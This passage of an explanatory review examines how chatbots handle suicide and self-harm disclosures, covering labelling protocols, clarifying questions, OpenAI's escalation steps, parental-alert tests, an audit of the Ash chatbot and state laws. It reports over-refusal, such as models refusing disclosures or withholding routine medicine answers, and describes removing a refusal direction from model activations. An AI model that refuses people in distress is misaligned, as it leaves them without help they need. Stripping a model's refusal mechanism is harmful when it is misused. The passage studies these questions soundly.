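Labels alone could reduce refusals on the Reddit posts while making flagged replies more common, as the first section described for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of flagged replies rose significantly for four of the eight models, including GPT-4o mini (from 39.4% to 56.7%) and Gemma-3-27B (from 51.7% to 64.4%), and no model improved significantly on these posts.

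On the posts from X, labels also changed the kind of problem in Gemma's replies. They cut the share that were inattentive from 11.9% to 6.2%, but raised the share with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included inappropriate advice to escalate and irrelevant or unreliable sources of help. Telling Gemma that a post concerned self-harm evidently prompted it to offer resources, but didn't help it choose good ones.

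The protocol alone significantly reduced the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts) and reduced refusals among the models that refused most. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with inaccurate information fell from 15.4% to 0.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 10.5% to 0.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With both labels and the protocol, all 24 comparisons improved. The table shows the range across the eight models.

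| Posts | Replies flagged, nothing added | Replies flagged, labels and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| r/SuicideWatch | 17.8–63.9% | 1.9–3.3% |
| Self-harm detection set | 13.4–45.8% | 2.7–6.1% |
| X | 14.8–24.3% | 2.1–6.6% |

These are large improvements, but the checklist may exaggerate them. The protocol calls for attentive replies with suitable resources, and the checklist penalises inattention and poor resources, so a model that follows the protocol will tend to score well whether or not the person feels helped. The judge, GPT-5-nano, wasn't told which condition had produced each reply, but the protocol's structure might have been easy to recognise.

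#### Removing refusal directly

Goel and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the activations of two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They had found this direction using only requests unrelated to suicide or self-harm. They tested each altered model on posts that included every disclosure it had originally refused.

Llama's refusal rate fell from 30–39%, depending on the set, to less than 1%. On the Reddit posts, the share of its replies that were flagged rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and the share that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. Flagged replies became more common in five of the six combinations of model and set, so refusing less did not by itself make replies safer.

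Part of this increase may occur because a refusal contains few statements that could be wrong. But another experiment suggests that the protocol does more than stop refusals. The researchers restored the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol. Refusals on the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies were flagged, compared with 44.7% without the protocol.

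#### Did the three levels matter?

The study didn't test equally good guidance without levels, so it can't show how much the levels contributed. A single set of instructions to acknowledge the distress, ask about safety and offer accurate resources might have worked just as well.

In the condition with both labels and the protocol, the labels assigned all the Reddit disclosures to the crisis level and all those in the other two sets to the elevated level, so they didn't give people in the same set different levels. The replies were still about as good as when models had the protocol alone. Most of the benefit on these posts seems to come from the content of the guidance.

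Levels may still be useful. The posts all came from collections about suicide or self-harm, and a protocol with levels should matter more when some users are in crisis and others are only having a bad week. To test that, researchers would need to compare the three-level protocol with a single level of equal quality, using posts from the whole range. They would also need to check whether each person got the right level of response, which a count of flagged problems doesn't measure.

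### Asking before answering

A model that can't tell what someone means could also ask. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that users and mental health professionals wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing, and to assess risk in tiers. One user had been talking about ageing and alcohol when the chatbot misread the conversation as a request for medical advice and refused. The professionals said a clinician would explore the need behind a request. These are preferences, and the participants recognised that such a system would involve trade-offs.

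In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured what models do once they know the user's purpose. They gave 398 harmful-looking requests a harmless purpose each and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. For each request, they made a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, with 18 items on average. In some conversations the simulated user explained their purpose, and in others they only objected, rephrased the request or made brief remarks.

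The table gives the results for four models. The last two columns show how often at least one reply was harmful, according to GPT-5.2.

| Model | Needs met by first reply | Needs met when purpose is stated at the start | Needs met after clarification | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
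| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Clarification made every model more useful. Some of the gain came from having more replies in which to cover the checklist, but conversations without clarification improved by only 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with 24 to 51 with it.

Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce something harmful. If each of Qwen's replies independently had the same 9% chance of being harmful, about a third of conversations would contain a harmful reply, given the average of four replies per conversation. The observed rate was 65%, so Qwen seems to have become more likely to give harmful replies as the conversation went on. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives 28%, but the observed rate was 12%. Whether asking a clarifying question is a good policy or a dangerous one may therefore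 depend on the model.

Conversations that began with a refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a partial or nearly full answer. A test that stops after the first message would not detect this.

How users responded also affected the model's next reply. Explaining a purpose without repeating the request made that reply more useful by about as much as asking again with the purpose included, but increased its harmfulness less than half as much. Complaining about a refusal made the next reply less useful than average and no safer. This is a problem for people in distress, who may be more likely to protest or fall silent than to explain themselves clearly.

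All the simulated users had harmless purposes, so the study shows what honest users gain from explaining themselves but not how well an explanation distinguishes them from people who lie. The theory section showed that a question is worth asking over a much narrower range of risk when people with harmful aims usually hide them. The users also volunteered their explanations, and the models had no instruction to ask for them, so the results don't show how often a model would ask a good question at the right time.

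#### Instructions to clarify

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether instructions can make models clarify or give limited help instead of complying or refusing. Across 13 models, a standing instruction to clarify raised the share of replies classified as clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. An instruction to give safe, limited help raised the share of such replies from 2.8% to 6.8%. Models can evidently respond in these ways, but a few lines of instruction don't make them do so reliably.

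The figure for limited help is the less certain of the two. A person checked 105 replies from the three frontier models and agreed with the automated label 69% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved limited help.

Models also appeared slightly worse at separating safe from unsafe requests when told to clarify (d′ of 2.28) than when told to answer (2.46). The drop may come partly from the scoring, which counted every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, even when a model responded to an unsafe request with a sensible question.

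#### Rewriting the request

A safeguard can also try to resolve the ambiguity without involving the user. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a separate model that considers the good and bad intentions that might be behind a request and sorts it into one of four levels, from completely unharmful to completely harmful. It can then rewrite the request to reduce the risk while keeping what is useful, before the main model answers it.

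Silently rewriting a request spares the user a clarifying question, but the system has to guess what they meant. If a message combines distress with a request for dangerous information, the rewrite might remove the words that would have prompted a supportive reply. Asking the question would let the user correct a wrong guess.

### The studies side by side

The table compares the main experiments by what they graded and what else could explain their results.

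| Study | What it graded | Compared with | Result | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, controlled pair | Safety, helpfulness and severity of replies | Refusal training | Safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful | Possible effect of the new policy; more constructive refusals; no self-harm category |
| Yuan and colleagues, production pair | The same | o3 | Safer by 9 points on dual-use and 10 on malicious prompts | The models differ in many other ways |
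| Zheng and colleagues, user study | Users' opinions of replies | Flat refusals and full answers | Partial answers liked more than refusals, full answers liked most | Participants played roles; partial answers hid what was missing |
| *Oyster-I* | Safety and willingness to return | The model before training | Constructive score rose from 0.32 to 0.50 | Raters imagined being the user; the gain came from safety |
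| Goel and colleagues | Refusals and problems in replies to disclosures | The same models without the protocol | Fewer flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons | Levels and good guidance came together; the checklist overlaps with the protocol |
| Zheng and colleagues, simulated conversations | Information supplied and harmfulness | Conversations without clarification | More useful replies, with a safety cost that varied by model | Every user was harmless; users explained without being asked |
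| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Type of reply | Other standing instructions | Clarification rose from 32% to 47%, limited help from 3% to 7% | Automated labels were unreliable for limited help |

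## What deployed systems do and what has been observed of them

Companies can respond to a risky conversation with more than the model's reply. ChatGPT, for example, can switch the user to another model, show a crisis line, send the conversation to human reviewers or alert someone the user knows. Most figures on these measures come from the companies themselves, and they rarely separate intermediate-risk conversations from emergencies.

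### What triggers each step

OpenAI has described its steps in a series of announcements. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company began moving some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which OpenAI said apply safety rules more consistently. Its newest steps, described in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), concern violence. The table lists the published triggers.

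| Response | Published trigger | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line in the reply | The user expresses suicidal intent | The model |
| Move to a reasoning model | Signs of acute distress | Automated detection |
| Alert to a parent with a linked account | Signs of acute distress in a teenager | OpenAI's systems |
| Alert to an adult's trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a "serious safety concern" | Automated monitoring, then trained reviewers |
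| End the chat, and perhaps pause the account after several such chats | The user seems fixated on violence | Automated detection |
| Review that can lead to a ban | The user is planning to harm others | A small trained team |

OpenAI has not published cut-offs for these trigger categories. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether someone with passive thoughts of death would count as a "serious safety concern", or match the categories to the levels of a clinical scale.

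The trusted contact alert has the most detailed procedure. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT warns the user of a possible alert before reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. Telling the user first is more honest than a secret alert, but it could lead someone to stop talking at a dangerous moment. OpenAI has published nothing on how often users stop talking after the warning.

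Human review is also hard to scale. If reviewers read the conversations of 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, they would have 12,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for 50 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

In 2025 OpenAI referred some threats against other people to the police, but not self-harm cases. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. We can't tell whether it reflects a strict or lenient cut-off without knowing how many conversations the reviewers read or how many of the referrals proved justified. OpenAI plans to start regular reports in early 2027.

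Ending a chat may be reasonable when someone keeps returning to violent fantasies, but it would be a poor response to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself harm them. They also found that AI companies had not agreed on when to escalate a conversation, or even how to identify suicidal thoughts.

### Grading the user instead of the request

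Some safeguards depend on the user's age. Rijo reports that under the November 2026 changes, ChatGPT withholds practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. An adult who sends the same message may get an answer.

Verified access works in the opposite direction. OpenAI offers less restricted models to security professionals and life-science researchers whose identity or institution it has checked. Verification lowers the probability that a request is harmful without changing the request. Suppose that 2% of all people who ask a particular question about malware mean harm, but only 0.1% of verified professionals do. Under the earlier assumptions for very serious harms, limited help is best when the probability of harm is between 0.6% and 9%. The general public should then get limited help and the professionals a full answer.

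Verifying users' jobs would work less well for suicide. A pharmacist has a good professional reason to ask about overdoses and may also be at risk of suicide, so checking someone's job is a poor way to judge their safety. Verification also can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

### The companies' own figures

The estimate of 1.2 million users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which put the share of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both figures depend on automated detection of something rare, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental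 health-related work* (2026), so 0.15% would now be at least 1.35 million people.

The October 2025 announcement also compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI examined | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated graders | 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Difficult long conversations | OpenAI's estimate | Over 95% reliable |
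| 630 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Real use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's estimate | 65% fewer replies fell short of the standard |

OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so 91% does not mean that 9% of real users in distress get a bad reply. The long conversations came from a different test set, so their higher figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer in long conversations than in short ones.

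The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgments across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. If about half of the replies were undesirable, two people guessing would agree half the time, so agreement corrected for chance would be only 0.42 to 0.54. A score of 91% therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's written standard, and it can't be read as clinicians approving of 91% of the replies, since they don't agree with one another that often.

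OpenAI also uses a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks only that the model produced nothing the company's policy forbids. A curt refusal to discuss someone's suicidal thoughts would presumably pass. None of the published results are broken down by the severity of the user's risk.

In Anthropic's December 2025 figures, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to nearly all single messages that were clearly concerning, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 56% of those conversations. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had begun, which is harder because the model may have to correct the earlier responses. Opus 4.5 then responded appropriately 70% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. These longer conversations probably include many ambiguous moments, but Anthropic gave no separate figure for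 those moments.

#### Remembering earlier signs of danger

OpenAI has since tried to give ChatGPT more of the context a clinician would have. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes when it detects signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time. If a user describes a plan and asks an ordinary-looking question a few days later, ChatGPT can take the plan into account when it answers.

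This approach to intermediate-risk requests is promising because it adds evidence instead of just moving the cut-off. OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations, after changes to training and policy, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. It did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

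The tests also leave out the people most likely to suffer from a mistaken summary, who are between everyday and high-risk users. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, and the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Neither result covers someone who had a bad week last month and now has a routine question about their medicine. If the summary makes ChatGPT withhold the answer, the system has become better at detecting danger but also more prone to over-refusal.

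### Outside tests of alerts to parents

Safety alerts performed badly in the one detailed outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and says that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates.

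In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then played teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, although the testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation.

OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That may explain some of the failures, but the institute found that an unspecified number of its other accounts had been linked for longer.

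Alerts did arrive in much longer tests on two other linked accounts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts on one account over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged 541 of these prompts serious enough to need crisis resources. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts on the second account produced two alerts, both within an hour.

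The evidence is consistent with the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is, but doesn't establish it. A system with a small chance of detecting each crisis message would also send more alerts over hundreds of messages than over one conversation. The two sets of accounts also differed in that the new ones were free and those that produced alerts after the launch were paid. Whatever the cause, parents can't rely on getting an alert after a child's first disclosure.

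ChatGPT's own replies were also unreliable after the launch, failing to refer the user to crisis resources in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought they should. Other products do better at involving other people. In the institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, except where licensed professionals were part of the service.

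### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Test accounts can't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary use. *Beyond Simulations* comes closer by auditing 20,000 conversations between users and Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the paper's authors work for Ash's maker, which has an interest in the result.

Ash has two safeguards that work separately. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources. The other safeguard is a classifier, in which a fast model flags any user message that might concern suicide or self-harm and a slower language model checks the flagged messages. If the second model confirms a flag, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. The conversational model can meanwhile continue an ordinary supportive conversation, for example when someone mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago.

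For the audit, another language model judged each conversation four times. If it found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judgments out of four needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged | 576 | 224 |
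| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the threshold in December because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms, so the threshold depended on staffing as well as risk.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. The third user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone after the conversation, so a missing hotline number does not necessarily mean a bad outcome.

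The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But in 264 of the 800, the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the safeguards had no case to miss. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier overlooked, the rate was 3.75%. If every conversation that the classifier caught did involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the rate for both safeguards together would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The true rate for flagged conversations lies between 0.56% and 3.75%.

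The same numbers are a good reason to have two safeguards. The classifier missed at least 15% of the genuine cases in this set, and the conversational model offered help in nearly all of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for different levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not react, but the conversational model understood and gave crisis resources.

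#### What six cases can show

The audit could have missed conversations that neither the classifier nor the judging model flagged. To check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how either system had labelled them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judging model had flagged all six, plus five harmless conversations, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

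The judging model caught all six cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. A model that caught only 80% of cases would catch six in a row about a quarter of the time. The sample can rule out a model that misses most cases, but it is too small to distinguish one that misses 1% from one that misses 20%.

The paper also reports an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which Ash fails to give resources. Only about 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so within that bound Ash could still be failing about half of the people who needed help. To show with similar confidence that Ash fails fewer than 5% of them, researchers would need about 60 genuine cases without a failure, which would require roughly 6,000 randomly chosen conversations.

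The audit provides little evidence about intermediate risk because the psychologists recorded only whether suicidal thoughts or self-harm were present. They did not distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan, and either case counted as a success if Ash provided a hotline. The users had also agreed to share their conversations for research, and may differ from those who refused.

### Clinicians and a test across risk levels

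VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, does assess whether the response suits the risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes how clinicians checked the test using the 90 simulated conversations mentioned in the first section. All the paper's authors work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

A language model scores each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI system. Some requirements increase with the user's level of risk. For instance, the chatbot should encourage a user at immediate risk to stay with another person. It loses points for asking needless safety questions of someone at no risk.

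GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave out dangerous information. The scoring model found details about possible suicide methods in only two of the 90 conversations. But it rated the chatbot as potentially harmful in half of the conversations, because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

Using the same scoring guide, clinicians agreed well with one another (0.77 after correcting for chance), and the scoring model's ratings agreed with their consensus (0.81). Still, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring models also missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially harmful, so a chatbot with a good score may still be unsafe.

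The test is weaker where cases are less clear. The scoring model agreed better with clinicians on users at imminent risk who spoke openly than on users who were at lower risk or said less about it, though these groups were small. The simulated users also matched their instructions poorly. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user spoke agreed with the intended level only 36.5% of the time. When clinicians disagreed with the intended level of risk, they nearly always rated it lower. Some conversations meant to test how a chatbot handles hidden danger may therefore have tested something easier or contained less danger than planned.

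### What the law asks for

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

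From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name a scale, a number of levels or a minimum accuracy. An operator might satisfy it by adapting the Columbia questions, or by testing a classifier against clinicians' labels. Either method could measure whether someone is having suicidal thoughts but, as the follow-up studies showed, would not reliably predict who will attempt suicide.

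New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services.

Both laws therefore require detection and one minimum response. They allow graded responses but don't require them, so an operator could comply by showing the same notice to someone with a passing thought of death and someone about to attempt suicide. SB 243 also requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions, which a cautious company might take as a reason to stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with people who bring it up.

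The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a service has many users in distress or that its classifier raises too many false alarms. Services would give readers far more information by reporting how many referrals a clinician would have endorsed, even in a small random sample.

### Effects on users

No published study of a deployed chatbot has measured whether its safeguards reduce suicide attempts or deaths. OpenAI's figures and the Ash audit assess what the systems did, and VERA-MH uses simulated people. Simpler outcomes are also missing, such as whether users called the crisis line or a trusted contact got in touch after an alert.

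According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI reported in its first report on teenage users that when ChatGPT suggested a break, teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes nearly half the time. But many chats end within any given five minutes, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder. The figure also doesn't measure how the teenagers felt afterwards.

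Nobody has measured the harm that safeguards might cause either. Some people may hide suicidal thoughts once they know a chatbot might alert a relative, and others may move to a product with fewer safeguards. A company could study this without withholding help from anyone in crisis. It could randomly choose which users to invite to add a trusted contact, then survey both groups some months later about self-harm, contact with friends and use of mental health care.
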